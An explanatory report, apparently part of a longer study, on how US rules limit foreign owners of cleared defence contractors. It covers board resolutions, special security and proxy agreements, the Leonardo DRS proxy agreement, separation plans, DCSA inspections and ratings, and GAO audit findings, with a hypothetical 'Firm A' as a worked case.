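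## Agreements that limit a foreign owner: from board resolution to proxy agreement

When DCSA finds that a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), the foreign owner may be able to keep its stake if it and the company accept limits on what the owner may do. The NISPOM rule describes several ways to set these limits. Under the mildest, the board of directors passes a resolution and the owner gives up almost nothing. Under the most severe, the owner hands its votes to government-approved US citizens, but keeps its share of the profits and a say in a few large decisions, such as a sale of the company.

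An older version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), separated agreements that mitigate foreign influence from agreements that negate it. Board resolutions, security control agreements and special security agreements mitigate it, because the owner keeps its rights and the company builds security measures around them. Proxy agreements and voting trusts negate it, because the owner gives up most of its rights. This is why a company under a proxy agreement can see the most sensitive information, while a company under a special security agreement may need extra permission.

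DCSA chooses an agreement based mainly on how much power the foreign owner has over the board and how sensitive the information is. The rule does not tie any agreement to a fixed percentage of ownership.

### Board resolutions

A board resolution may be enough when a foreign shareholder does not have the votes to elect a director and has no other right to a board seat. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide for companies, gives the example of a British citizen who owns 10% of the voting stock and cannot appoint anyone to the board.

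In the resolution, the directors name the foreign shareholder and state the number and type of shares it owns. They acknowledge the company's duty to follow the programme's rules and certify that the shareholder does not need classified information, will not have it, and can be kept away from it. *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, part of ISOO's directive in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires a promise that the company will not let the shareholder or its representatives hold any position from which they could influence the company's classified work. Every year the board certifies to DCSA that the resolution is still effective.

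The board's membership stays the same, and the rule does not restrict which classified information the company can see. That is reasonable for a shareholder with so little power. The British citizen would need help from the company's managers to reach a classified file, and their board has promised in writing to keep him out.

A board resolution might be enough for the venture fund's 8% stake in Firm A, if the fund has foreign investors and no right to a board seat. But the resolution has to name the foreign shareholders, so a fund manager who refuses to identify them could block even this mildest measure.

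### Security control agreements

A shareholder with a seat on the board has more influence, because its representative hears the company's plans and votes on them. If the company is still under US control, DCSA can accept a security control agreement (SCA). In DCSA's example, a Danish corporation owns 25% of the voting stock, which entitles it to appoint one or more directors. DCSA calls directors who represent the foreign owner "inside directors".

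An SCA requires at least one outside director, a cleared US citizen with no ties to the company or the foreign owner. In *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update*, Kitzman (2023), then chief of the DCSA division that vets companies, describes the outside directors' role as balancing the inside directors. The company must also set up a government security committee, a permanent group of cleared directors that oversees its classified work.

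The foreign shareholder keeps its votes and can vote on a merger or a sale like any other shareholder, but it normally cannot decide the matter alone. The company can see any classified information that its clearance level allows, including proscribed information. Each year the chair of the security committee reports to DCSA on how the company has carried out the agreement. The report must cover every breach, even an accidental one, and any change in the company's owners or senior managers.

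Whether a large minority shareholder controls a company depends partly on how widely the other shares are spread. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control*, which covers official reviews of foreign acquisitions, lists a "dominant minority" of the votes among the possible sources of control. DCSA's material is not entirely consistent on whether a minority stake can give control. The NISPOM rule reserves the SCA for companies under US control, while Kitzman's summary describes the foreign shareholder under an SCA as holding a minority stake "sufficient to control".

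### Special security agreements

When a foreign owner does control the company, the least restrictive agreement normally available is a special security agreement (SSA). The owner can put representatives on the board, though not a majority, and can take a direct part in running the business. The agreement denies the owner unauthorized access to classified information.

DCSA's guide describes a board with three outside directors, one or two company officers who are cleared US citizens, and one or two inside directors, who have no clearance. The inside directors therefore hold between a sixth and a third of the seats. Kitzman adds that the outside directors must outnumber the inside directors.

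The officers' votes can be decisive. On a board with three outside directors, two inside directors and two officers, the officers and inside directors could together outvote the outside directors on a commercial question. The officers are cleared US citizens, but their careers depend on a company that the foreign owner controls. Inside directors do not sit on the security committee, so the three outside directors would outvote the two officers there.

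The owner also keeps its rights as a shareholder, although the outside directors monitor how it uses them. It can still vote to sell, merge or dissolve the company. The rule does not list decisions reserved for the owner under an SSA, presumably because the owner has not given up its votes.

Because the foreign owner keeps this role, the company may face limits on the information it can see. It can work with Secret information outside the special categories, but it may need a separate finding, called a national interest determination, for proscribed information.

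BAE Systems, Inc., the US arm of the British defence company BAE Systems plc, operates under an SSA with its parent and the US government. According to a company press release (BAE Systems, 2024), the outside directors help to oversee compliance with US security and export rules, and the agreement allows the company to supply the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't cover how often the outside directors disagree with the parent. But a foreign-controlled company can evidently do sensitive work while its owner is still represented on the board.

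### Proxy agreements and voting trusts

A proxy agreement takes the owner out of day-to-day management. The owner transfers its voting rights to proxy holders (three, according to DCSA's guide), who are cleared US citizens approved by the government. They all join the board, vote the shares as if they owned them, and are the only ones who can elect the other directors. According to Kitzman's summary, the board cannot include inside directors.

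Under the rule, the agreement can require the proxy holders to get the foreign owner's approval before the company does any of the following:

- sells its assets or a substantial part of them;
- pledges or mortgages its assets or shares;
- merges or reorganizes;
- dissolves;
- files for bankruptcy.

Any of these could wipe out the owner's investment or fundamentally change it. The rule does not list unsecured borrowing, so the proxy holders could decide on that themselves unless the agreement reserved it for the owner. The owner can also consult the proxy holders as the agreement allows, and it remains the beneficiary of the shares.

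The company must be able to operate as a viable business without the owner, so a subsidiary that relies on its parent for cash or sales staff would have to reorganize first.

In return, the company's foreign ownership no longer limits its access to classified information. It can compete for any classified contract and see proscribed information without a national interest determination. According to ISOO's directive, a proxy agreement can effectively negate even a foreign government's control.

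A voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title in the company to the trustees. DCSA calls the two arrangements substantially identical. Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance officers, ranks the proxy agreement as more intrusive, though the opposite order seems more natural because the owner in a voting trust loses both title and votes. The difference matters little for security, because the same kind of people vote the shares in both cases.

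| Agreement | When it may be used | Board | What the owner may still decide | Classified information | Yearly duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Foreign shareholder cannot elect or appoint a director | No change | Votes its shares | No added limit | Board certifies that the resolution is still effective |
| Security control agreement | Foreign shareholder has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | At least one outside director, alongside the inside directors | Votes its shares and has a voice on the board | No added limit | Security committee chair reports on compliance |
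| Special security agreement | Foreign owner controls the company | Usually three outside directors, one or two cleared officers and one or two inside directors | Votes its shares, including on a sale, merger or dissolution, and has a minority voice on the board | Proscribed information may require a national interest determination | Security committee chair reports; committee members and outside directors certify |
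| Proxy agreement | Foreign owner controls the company | Usually three proxy holders and the directors they elect | Approves a sale, merger, pledge of assets, dissolution or bankruptcy | No added limit | Security committee chair reports; committee members and proxy holders certify |
| Voting trust | Foreign owner controls the company | Usually three trustees and the directors they elect | Same as under a proxy agreement, but the owner also gives up title | No added limit | Security committee chair reports; committee members and trustees certify |

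All these agreements except the board resolution also come with plans for controlling technology and, in many cases, communications between the company and its owner. DCSA does not treat an agreement as final until DCSA has approved any of these plans it requires. It can also combine agreements when no single one fits.

### A proxy agreement in practice

Leonardo DRS's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, contains the full text of a working proxy agreement. Leonardo DRS makes sensors, naval power systems and other defence equipment in the United States. A US holding company owns about 72% of it, and the remaining shares trade on Nasdaq. Leonardo S.p.A., an Italian defence company, owns all of the holding company, partly through an Italian subsidiary. The Italian government owns about 30% of Leonardo S.p.A., so its economic interest in Leonardo DRS is roughly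 22% (0.30 × 0.72).

Firm A has a similar structure, with a US holding company between the foreign owner and the business that needs the clearance. Leonardo's holding company and both Italian companies above it signed the agreement, along with Leonardo DRS, the proxy holders and the Department of Defense.

The agreement took effect on 1 March 2025. Before that, Leonardo DRS had operated under an interim version permitted by a February 2021 commitment letter. The final agreement requires at least five proxy holders, more than the three in DCSA's guide. They choose the chief executive and up to three other directors from candidates the holding company proposes. Even if the board grows, proxy holders must fill at least half its seats. A candidate with existing ties to Leonardo can become a director if DCSA approves in advance, which is more permissive than the rule in Kitzman's summary. DCSA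 warns in its guide that actual agreements differ from its templates.

The proxy holders must act in good faith and put the US national interest first. Where the national interest allows, they must also serve the best interests of the company and its shareholder, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The agreement requires them to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests, so they may not run the company badly just because its majority owner is foreign.

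Leonardo kept more rights than the rule's short list might suggest. Outside ordinary business, the proxy holders need the owner's written approval for any purchase or sale worth more than 2% of the previous year's revenue, or for deals that together exceed 5% in a calendar year. The figures in Leonardo DRS's 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) add up to revenue of about $3.65 billion, so the limits for 2026 are about $73 million for a single deal and $182 million for the year. The proxy holders also need approval to merge or dissolve the company, file for bankruptcy, sell defence patents outside the normal course of business, or borrow beyond the debt limit in the company's operating plan.

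Another clause lets the holding company request one of these reserved actions in writing. The proxy holders must then take the steps needed to approve it, as "applicable agreements and policies" require. On its face, this lets the owner start a sale of the company as well as block one. A June 2025 cooperation agreement added further consent rights, for example over a change of auditor or the creation of a new class of shares. According to the annual report, however, the cooperation agreement is subject to the proxy agreement.

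Leonardo can still receive budgets, performance reviews and financial results for each line of business. It can ask to meet the proxy holders once a year, and more often if they all agree, but its suggestions do not bind them. The proxy holders must report to DCSA any communication they consider an attempt at prohibited influence.

Every year, the chief executive and the chair of the security committee send DCSA a report. They describe any breaches and list the classified contracts, with the share of income that each provides. They also identify foreign creditors, significant foreign sources of income and any foreign person known to hold 5% or more of the stock. DCSA therefore receives again much of the information on SF 328, the form for declaring foreign interests.

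If a party commits a material breach, the government can transfer Leonardo DRS's classified contracts to another company at Leonardo DRS's expense. It can also terminate the contracts, revoke the clearance or bar the company from all federal contracts. The company earned 80% of its 2025 revenue from US government work, so the company and its owner have a strong financial reason to comply. After five years, the agreement continues for 30 days at a time until the parties sign a replacement.

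### Who may stand between owner and company

These agreements work only if the proxy holders and outside directors are willing to refuse the owner. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore restricts who can be an outside director, proxy holder or trustee. Each must be a US citizen living in the United States and eligible for access to classified information at the level of the company's clearance. New appointees must be "completely disinterested", meaning they have had no earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. DCSA can also consider how many other boards a candidate sits on, and for how long.

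The ban on earlier ties covers more than obvious conflicts of interest. A former executive of the foreign owner might still receive its pension or hope to work for it again. A former employee of the cleared company might be loyal only to old colleagues, but slow to question them when they share too much with the owner. DCSA would find it hard to judge such loyalties one candidate at a time, so a flat ban is easier to apply. Leonardo DRS's agreement also forbids proxy holders to form new relationships with the owner or the company, except those it requires or permits.

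Service in one of these roles does not itself count as earlier involvement. Otherwise, no outside director could serve a second term. The exception also helps with recruitment, because presumably few people have the clearance, the business experience and the lack of ties. But it allows a person to make something of a career of such posts, and owners take part in appointments.

At Leonardo DRS, the holding company chooses the proxy holders, and DCSA approves each new one. Under the 2025 agreement, the holding company can reappoint a proxy holder without DCSA's approval if that person has served continuously. A proxy holder who wants another three-year term therefore has some reason to keep the owner content. Other terms reduce this pressure. The holding company cannot cut proxy holders' pay during their tenure. It can remove one on its own authority only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct,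 and it must give DCSA 20 days' notice. The board nominees in Leonardo DRS (2026) include at least four of the five proxy holders who signed the 2025 agreement.

Under the rule, outside directors must be able to keep the owner separate from the company's classified work, while proxy holders and trustees must insulate the whole company from the owner.

### The national interest determination

Under an SSA, the owner's representatives help to run a company that handles classified information. If a contracting agency wants that company to see proscribed information, DCSA may first have to decide whether the access is consistent with US national security interests. Its decision is called a national interest determination (NID), and ISOO's directive sets out the steps:

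1. The contracting agency explains why the company needs access and describes the information.
2. DCSA decides whether the access is consistent with US national security interests.
3. If the information belongs to a category that another agency controls, DCSA asks that agency to agree. For Restricted Data, for example, it asks the Department of Energy.
4. The controlling agency has 30 days to agree, refuse or ask for more information.

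The controlling agency can exceed the 30-day limit if it asks for more information, but it must update DCSA every 30 days until it decides. A company that needs several categories can start on each one as soon as the agency in charge of it agrees, so one slow agency does not delay the other categories.

If a controlling agency refuses, the company cannot see that category. DCSA must then consider whether the reasons for the refusal also cast doubt on the company's clearance or call for a different agreement. If DCSA cannot reach a favourable determination itself, it must consider an alternative to an SSA, such as a proxy agreement, or reassess the company's eligibility.

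A controlling agency can agree to access for one contract, for a whole programme, or for all future work with the same category. Companies usually do not need a new agreement to renew a contract on the same terms. DCSA must review a company's access if its security record falls below satisfactory, a threat assessment points to a risk, or its foreign ownership changes materially.

Section 842 of Public Law 115-232, the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, removed the NID requirement for some companies with allied owners. From 1 October 2020, a "covered NTIB entity" operating under an SSA does not need a NID as a condition of access to proscribed information, according to the text reproduced in Wifcon's *Removal of National Interest Determination Requirements for Certain Entities*. The NTIB, or national technology and industrial base, is a legal term for industry in the United States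 and a few close allies. According to Mondaq's *Defense Authorization Bill Repeals NID Requirement*, the allied members at the time were Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, which had found the requirement particularly vexing.

The exemption depends on the owner's country, and friendly relations with the United States are not enough. Italy was not on the list, so the statute as it then stood would not have exempted Leonardo DRS from the NID requirement if it had chosen an SSA. BAE Systems, Inc., which has a British parent, seems to be the kind of company Congress meant to exempt.

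Section 842 removes only the requirement for a national interest determination (NID). The usual conditions for access still apply, and the NISPOM rule lets agency heads limit or deny access to information under their authority.

### Influence without ownership

A company with no foreign shareholders can be under FOCI because it has a foreign lender or customer. Replacing its directors would not help much, so the rule includes measures aimed at the source of the influence.

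Suppose a cleared software company has borrowed from a foreign bank, and the loan agreement lets the bank veto new managers. The company could negotiate the veto away or refinance with a US lender. If a foreign customer provides a third of its revenue, the company could look for other customers or show DCSA that it would survive without this one. It might also resolve a problem debt, separate the division that does classified work from the rest of the business, or assign particular directors to oversee the foreign relationship.

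The board can also pass a special resolution, which Kitzman associates with risks from the company's operations and from foreign influence. A resolution costs little, but it leaves the loan and the customer in place. Ending a contract or finding new customers can cost much more, but it removes more of the foreign party's power over the company. DCSA can require a combination of these measures, and the choice presumably depends on how much damage the foreign party could do.

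### Limited clearances for foreign-owned companies

Sometimes an agency needs a foreign-owned company whose owner cannot or will not accept any of these agreements. In exceptional circumstances, DCSA can grant the company a limited clearance that leaves the foreign ownership unmitigated and instead restricts the information the company can access. Like the ordinary limited clearance, it covers a single contract or circumstance and ends when the company no longer needs access.

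The contracting agency must confirm that access is essential to the contract and, under ISOO's directive, accept the risk of leaving the foreign control in place. Normally, the United States must have an industrial security agreement with the owner's country, under which that country's government has accepted obligations concerning classified information. If that government also gives security assurances about its citizens, they can hold key management posts other than facility security officer, who must be a US citizen.

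Without an industrial security agreement, DCSA can grant a limited clearance only in extraordinary circumstances and for a compelling need, and the company must then meet every requirement of the rule. If a foreign government owns or controls the company, a limited clearance cannot cover proscribed information.

A foreign government can also sponsor a foreign company's US subsidiary for a limited clearance, so that the subsidiary can work on that government's own classified information. Because the information belongs to the sponsor, the usual concern about foreign access largely does not apply.

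### Firm A with an allied owner

Suppose the group behind Firm A is a private British investment company with a clean record, and the agency's contract requires access to Secret information. A board resolution would not be suitable because the group can elect directors through the US holding company. An SCA would not be suitable because Firm A is not under US control.

The group's economic interest in Firm A is only 33%, but that does not change the result. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* describes the rules in the 1990s, which required contractors with majority foreign ownership to accept an SSA, a proxy agreement or a voting trust. The rule now refers to a foreign interest that "effectively owns or controls" a company, which describes the group's position better than any single percentage.

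DCSA would probably accept an SSA. Firm A's board might consist of three outside directors, the chief executive and one representative of the group. The group could still set commercial goals with the other directors and vote on a sale, while the outside directors and the chief executive oversaw classified work. A proxy agreement would give DCSA more protection than the contract seems to need, and the group would lose its say in a business it has paid for.

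If the agency later needed Firm A to handle Top Secret information, British ownership would be an advantage, because Section 842 should remove the need for a NID if DCSA accepts Firm A as a covered entity despite any other foreign investors in the chain. With an owner in Italy or Japan, Firm A would probably need a NID or a proxy agreement. The group would have to choose between keeping its place on the board and getting faster access to the new work.

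If a foreign person had influence over the venture fund's 8% stake, Firm A might need a board resolution about it in addition to the SSA.

### Firm A with an owner from a hostile state

Now suppose the group belongs to a foreign government whose intelligence services regularly spy on American companies. The percentages are the same, but government ownership and a record of espionage count against Firm A.

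An SSA would be a poor choice because it would put the group's representatives on the board of a company that writes exploits and knows the weaknesses of its clients' networks. Much of that knowledge is not classified, so the board's security committee might have no reason to keep it from those representatives. A limited clearance would be just as unsuitable, because the United States would be unlikely to have an industrial security agreement with such a government.

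DCSA could therefore accept nothing less than a proxy agreement or a voting trust. On paper, either one can negate a foreign government's control, and the rule does not exclude any country by name. The terms would have to be stricter than Leonardo's. Detailed financial reports from a firm of 60 people could reveal how much work it does for a particular agency. An owner with a contractual right to demand a sale could use it to move the firm, with its staff and tools, to a buyer the owner preferred.

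DCSA is more likely to refuse, because it could well conclude that no measure would be sufficient. The proxy holders would have to keep out an owner with the resources of a state and a strong interest in getting in, and Firm A would have few staff to help them. The agency could also hire a competitor with no foreign owner, so it would be hard to argue that the government should take the risk.

The group could instead sell most of its stake in the holding company. If it kept only 10%, with no right to appoint directors there or at Firm A, a board resolution might be enough, as it is for the British shareholder in DCSA's example. DCSA would still consider the owner's government and that government's record of espionage, and could decide that even 10% was too much.

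## Separation in daily work and continuing inspection

Suppose Firm A signs a special security agreement (SSA) and fills its new board seats. The foreign group no longer has a majority on the board, but its staff may still run Firm A's computers, do its payroll or hold the keys to its office. If so, they could learn about classified work without a board vote. The agreement works only if people inside the company have a duty to monitor its dealings with the owner, and if written plans specify which dealings are allowed.

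### The security committee and the security officer

Most of that duty falls on the cleared directors who sit on the government security committee. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the committee's members must ensure that the company maintains its own rules for protecting classified information and that someone promptly investigates and reports violations.

Outside directors are rarely in the building, so they rely on the facility security officer, who attends the committee's meetings as its principal adviser and works under its authority. Management picks the officer, but the committee's chair must approve the choice and any replacement. A chief executive could still cut the officer's budget or assign the officer other work, because the rule's passage on the committee doesn't mention either. DCSA lists a technology control officer as the committee's other adviser. This person's concerns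 include export-controlled information, which companies may not pass to foreigners without authorization.

### Foreign employees and visitors

A technology control plan keeps employees and visitors who are not US citizens away from information they are not authorized to see. It can call for distinctive badges, escorts, separate work areas and security briefings. If a foreign employee needs controlled information, the plan must limit access to what the government has approved, for example in an export licence.

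DCSA must approve the plan. The Defense Security Service (DSS), which became part of DCSA in 2019, could require a plan even from a company with only a board resolution. According to its *FOCI Action Plan*, DSS did so when the company had foreign board members or needed extra protection.

The plan's weak point is its reliance on citizenship. An American employee who hopes for a job at the parent company would wear the ordinary badge and need no escort. Need-to-know rules should keep that employee away from other people's classified files, but they don't protect the files the employee uses every day.

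### Email and networks

The electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from its owner's. The company must give DCSA a detailed description and a diagram of which networks it will share with the owner and which it will protect from the owner. Depending on the company, the description covers firewalls, remote administration, maintenance and separate email servers. The plan also covers telephone and video calls.

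DSS's *Electronic Communications Plan (ECP)* made the security committee responsible for writing these policies, which had to prevent unauthorized disclosures and stop the owner from using the same channels to influence the company in ways that could harm classified contracts. An email in which a parent company's manager suggests whom to put on a classified project could therefore be a problem even if it contains no secrets.

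The diagram that DCSA approves shows only how the company intends to connect its systems. An employee can still call the parent from a personal phone, and the company's systems will have no record of it. Records of calls on office phones may be sparse too, since an archived DCSA page lists a memo removing an earlier requirement for phone logs. DCSA also asks companies that have an outside provider run their networks to explain how they will prevent export violations, because the provider's administrators may be able to see much of what is on those networks.

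### Services shared with the owner

Corporate groups save money by having one company do the payroll, legal work or recruiting for the others. A company under one of these agreements needs approval for such arrangements through an affiliated operations plan, called the shared-services plan here. DSS's *Navigating the Affiliated Operations Plan*, a guide for companies, defines the arrangements broadly. Any of the following counts:

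- the company gets an economic benefit from its owner, such as payroll software at below the market price;
- an internal procedure gives the owner some hold over the company, such as a yearly report on what each employee earns;
- the company does a service for the owner, such as its accounting;
- both use the same outside supplier, such as a health insurer;
- the two make a commercial contract or do joint research, even on equal terms;
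- they share staff, for example an accountant who works part-time as the owner's treasurer.

The payroll example shows why DSS cared about services that involve no secrets. If the owner threatened to withdraw the software, the company's managers might do what the owner wanted rather than pay more for a replacement.

For each service, the company has to describe who provides it, who pays, what it would cost the company to do the work alone and what information changes hands. It also has to explain the risks and how the security committee and the government will each check on them. A plan usually went through two or three drafts before DSS's field office, regional office, lawyers and senior leaders considered it. DSS had to approve the plan before the company could start the service, except in unusual circumstances, which the company had to report promptly.

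DSS refused services when the company could not reduce their risks enough. Its examples of these risks include the provider's staff seeing classified or sensitive information, and the company no longer looking like a separate business to its own employees or customers.

The easiest way to bypass this plan is to overlook a shared service. Staff who have always called the parent's lawyer with quick questions may not realize that this counts, although DSS included even non-binding legal advice. The security officer may discover the arrangement only by reading emails and visit requests. An owner could also work through a supplier that both companies use, so DSS's inspectors asked who held the contract with that supplier.

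### Shared and neighbouring premises

A cleared company generally cannot share premises with its foreign parent or the parent's other businesses. DSS had sole discretion to decide whether companies were too close together, and could count those in the same building, on the same campus or in adjoining buildings. A company near its parent needs an approved facilities location plan, and under DSS, lacking one could lower the company's security rating.

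The company must show how it will control its own space. DSS's *Facilities Location Plan Template* (2012) asked for floor plans, access controls and a list of every common area, including car parks, cafeterias and gyms. Listing common areas is sensible because colleagues talk there, but no floor plan can stop them from meeting elsewhere. A lease can also undo the separation if the parent owns the building and keeps a right to enter it. DSS's guide on shared services told companies to check for this.

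### Visits, yearly reports and changes

Under an SSA, the security committee decides how much notice the company needs before a routine business visit by the owner's staff. Proxy agreements have no category of routine visits, so presumably each visit needs its own justification. The security officer reviews visit requests and electronic communications together, which can reveal patterns that a single visit would not. For example, a parent company's sales director who visits before every bid might be setting the price.

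DCSA must meet the security committee at least once a year to discuss whether the company has kept to the agreement, whether any part of it is impractical and whether the controls need adjusting. The chair's yearly compliance report must explain changes to security procedures and what the company did to prevent each breach from recurring. Where a company shared services, the committee had to certify to DSS that those services gave the owner no undue control. Much of this evidence comes from the company, so DCSA learns about a hidden arrangement this way only if the committee has already found it.

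Besides updating its SF 328, any cleared company, foreign-owned or not, must tell DCSA about a change of control, new key managers, a new address or an approaching bankruptcy without waiting for the yearly report. It must also report discussions that "may reasonably lead to" effective foreign ownership or control. This requirement is broader than the separate duty to report negotiations, and it probably covers serious exploratory talks with a buyer.

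A cleared subcontractor must also tell DCSA if it learns something suggesting that its prime contractor cannot protect classified information, and a cleared prime contractor must report the same about its subcontractors.

### What a security review covers

Each company must inspect itself at least once a year. The senior management official certifies to DCSA in writing that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results and that the company has corrected any problems it found.

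DCSA also conducts its own security reviews. It usually gives notice but can arrive unannounced, and it can examine employees and every area and container under the company's control. A company that refuses to take part cannot keep its clearance.

According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, reviewers compare the company's internal processes with the NISPOM rule and look for gaps. They discuss how an adversary might approach that facility and whether its defences would work. They also check that the company has fixed earlier problems. At a company with a shared-services plan, DSS inspectors compared the services in use with those the agency had approved, read supplier contracts and interviewed staff.

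According to GAO, DCSA conducted over 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025, enough to cover about 37% of its roughly 12,500 facilities. At this pace, an average facility would wait about 2.7 years between reviews, while Department of Defense guidance sets a general baseline of 12 or 18 months.

HSToday's *Improved Risk Management and Stakeholder Engagement Needed* reports that DCSA conducts less than 40% of its required inspections. That figure is consistent with a requirement to review every facility once a year. If every facility were on the 18-month cycle, DCSA would have to conduct about 8,300 reviews a year and would still have completed only about 55% of them.

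In August 2026 the Department of Defense sent auditors a plan to update review timelines according to risk by the end of September 2027 (GAO, 2026). If the new policy lengthens the interval between reviews for low-risk facilities, the gap could shrink without any additional inspections.

### Ratings and what follows a bad one

DCSA rates each company after a review, first deciding whether the company is in "general conformity" with the rule. DCSA's *Intro to the Security Rating Score* defines this as having no critical vulnerabilities, no serious vulnerabilities that run through the whole security programme and no serious security issue. A facility that stores classified material can have one isolated serious vulnerability and still conform, and a facility that also has classified computer systems can have two. A facility with neither can have none, presumably because it has fewer requirements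 to meet.

A company in general conformity starts with 100 points and can earn more by meeting further criteria.

| In general conformity? | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 151–160 | Superior |
| Yes | 131–150 | Commendable |
| Yes | 100–130 | Satisfactory |
| No | 90 | Satisfactory |
| No | 70 | Marginal |
| No | 50 | Unsatisfactory |

A satisfactory rating can therefore go to a company that met the standard without earning many extra points or to one that failed it, but not badly enough for a lower rating, and only the score distinguishes the two.

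DCSA can invalidate or revoke a clearance over certain vulnerabilities. In less serious cases, the company has to correct the fault. DSS's procedure for shared services shows how enforcement could escalate. DSS sent the company a letter with a deadline, and if it did not promptly receive an acceptable answer, it ordered the company to end the service immediately. If the answer was acceptable, the service could continue, perhaps under a stricter plan. Repeated and systemic breaches put the clearance at risk.

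### If the parent runs Firm A's email, sign-in system and cloud accounts

If the IT department of Firm A's holding company runs all three, they would count as shared services even though the holding company is American, because DSS's definition of an affiliate includes any entity that directly or indirectly controls the cleared company. Firm A would have to list them in its shared-services plan and show them in its electronic communications plan.

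Email administrators can often open or copy mailboxes, and cloud administrators can often copy files and backups. Control of the sign-in system usually gives even more access, because someone who can reset a tester's password may be able to log in as the tester on every system that accepts it. Firm A should have no classified files on any of these systems, but its emails could still reveal which testers work for the agency, and its cloud storage could hold reports on weaknesses in clients' networks.

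DSS's guide told companies to expect questions about who has administrator rights and whom they work for, who runs the help desk, where the servers and backups are, and whether any support staff are not US citizens. Firm A's answer to most of these would be "the holding company." Since the holding company's staff could access sensitive information and perhaps the agency's data, DCSA would probably not approve the arrangement as it stands.

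Firm A would then have to make these changes:

1. Set up its own email and sign-in system, with administrators who report to its own managers.
2. Buy its cloud services under its own contract and move its files there.
3. Close every administrator account and password-recovery route that the holding company's staff could use.
4. Secure or delete the old mailboxes and backups that the holding company still has.

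If Firm A and the holding company bought cloud services from the same supplier, Firm A would still have to declare the overlap under DSS's test for shared suppliers. The two companies would need separate contracts and accounts. The holding company could keep receiving financial reports in a format the security committee had approved, with customer and employee names masked.

Keeping the old system and logging the administrators' actions would be cheaper, but the administrators might be able to alter the logs unless Firm A stored copies beyond their reach. The logs would also reveal the copying of a mailbox only after it had happened.

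The sign-in system would matter just as much if Firm A obtained privileged AI security access. An administrator at the holding company could reset a tester's password and use the model from the tester's account, and the AI developer's usage monitoring might not detect that the user wasn't the vetted employee.

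## How well company clearance has worked

In theory, a special security agreement (SSA) should make it hard for Firm A's foreign owner to learn about classified work. The best public evidence on how well the system works comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its auditors have documented fairly well how often the government inspects cleared companies and what faults it finds, but they have learned much less about whether the programme keeps secrets safe.

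### What auditors found between 2004 and 2018

GAO's 2008 testimony *Department of Defense* summarizes two earlier audits of the Defense Security Service (DSS), DCSA's predecessor. The 2004 audit covered DSS's general oversight of cleared facilities and its response to possible compromises of classified information. GAO recommended that DSS regularly analyse the information it collected to evaluate whether its oversight reduced the risk of a compromise, which DSS evidently could not yet do. DSS later adopted a strategic plan with performance goals, and GAO noted only that these "may inform" its oversight.

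GAO's 2005 audit found that DSS relied on companies under FOCI to report their own foreign business transactions, such as a foreign acquisition. According to Washington Technology's *Infotech and the law* (2005), the auditors also found cases of unmitigated foreign influence and concluded that DSS lacked the knowledge and controls to deal with the risk. A company that reported a foreign buyer late could apparently keep its clearance for a while with no limits on its new owner.

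By 2018, DSS had become better at identifying foreign influence but was short of resources (GAO, *Protecting Classified Information*). The clearance process still relies on self-reporting, as Firm A's SF 328 answers about its venture fund show.

The 2018 audit took place while the Defense Security Service (DSS) was changing how it oversaw companies. The DSS information sheet *An Agency in Transition* says that adversaries were successfully stealing national security information and technology. This was a frank admission from the agency responsible for preventing such theft, though DSS was also making the case for a new approach. GAO found that DSS had not settled how it would share the work with intelligence agencies and contractors. Nextgov's *Agency That Vets Pentagon Contractors’ Security Isn’t Keeping Up With the Threat* (2018) reported the auditors' warning that, until DSS did so, it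 would be difficult to tell whether the new approach protected classified information.

### Inspections and faults since 2021

For its 2026 audit, GAO analysed DCSA's records for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 and held 12 focus groups with 80 of the agency's regional staff, about 24% of that workforce. Security reviews fell to 49 in 2021 because of the pandemic, then rose to 2,775 in 2022 and 3,618 in 2023, when DCSA reached about 38% of the 9,611 facilities it was responsible for reviewing. Reviews rose to 4,692 in 2024 and stayed almost the same in 2025.

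One participant recalled that, when on-site visits resumed after being interrupted by the pandemic, staff found many tasks that companies had neglected, including software patches and updates. DCSA officials also told GAO that, for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a company's security programme that someone could exploit.

This is reasonable evidence that inspections make companies follow the rules, but it has limits. The estimate comes from an agency that has asked for more inspectors. DCSA also does not choose at random which facilities wait for a review, so those with late reviews may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. And a neglected software update might lead to a leak, but it does not show that one happened.

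In September 2025, 1,032 vulnerabilities were still open after a review:

| Category | Examples of what goes wrong | Open vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Faulty security or insider threat procedures | 231 | 22.4% |
| Training and briefings | Missing initial or refresher training | 204 | 19.8% |
| Decisions on who may have access | Poor records of access, missing nondisclosure agreements | 162 | 15.7% |
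| Reporting | Failure to report events that affect the eligibility of a company or employee | 137 | 13.3% |
| Computer systems | Weak plans for monitoring systems or containing data spills | 111 | 10.8% |
| Ten other categories | Storage of classified material, subcontracting | 187 | 18.1% |

These figures are a snapshot, so they leave out vulnerabilities that companies had already fixed. About 78% of the open vulnerabilities had been open for 90 days or less, which suggests that most companies don't ignore DCSA for long.

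DCSA also recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. A violation means breaking the rules in a way that could reasonably result in the loss or compromise of classified information. By the end of the year DCSA had closed 576 of them, after an average of 67 days. The remaining 239 had been open for about 101 days on average.

Companies reported most of the violations themselves, which makes the total hard to interpret. A company that reports five data spills in a year may be careless, or it may be better than its competitors at noticing them. If DCSA persuaded every company to report more honestly, the number of reported violations would rise while security improved.

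The audit's statistics mostly cover faults and how long companies take to fix them. To judge how firmly DCSA acts on what it finds, an outsider would also need to know how many companies received each security rating and how many lost their clearances. DCSA's published scoring method does not show how often companies fail.

### Foreign owners in the record

The vulnerability figures don't separate foreign-owned companies from the rest. A company that hid a change of owner would presumably be counted under "reporting", the same category as one that forgot to report an employee's trip abroad.

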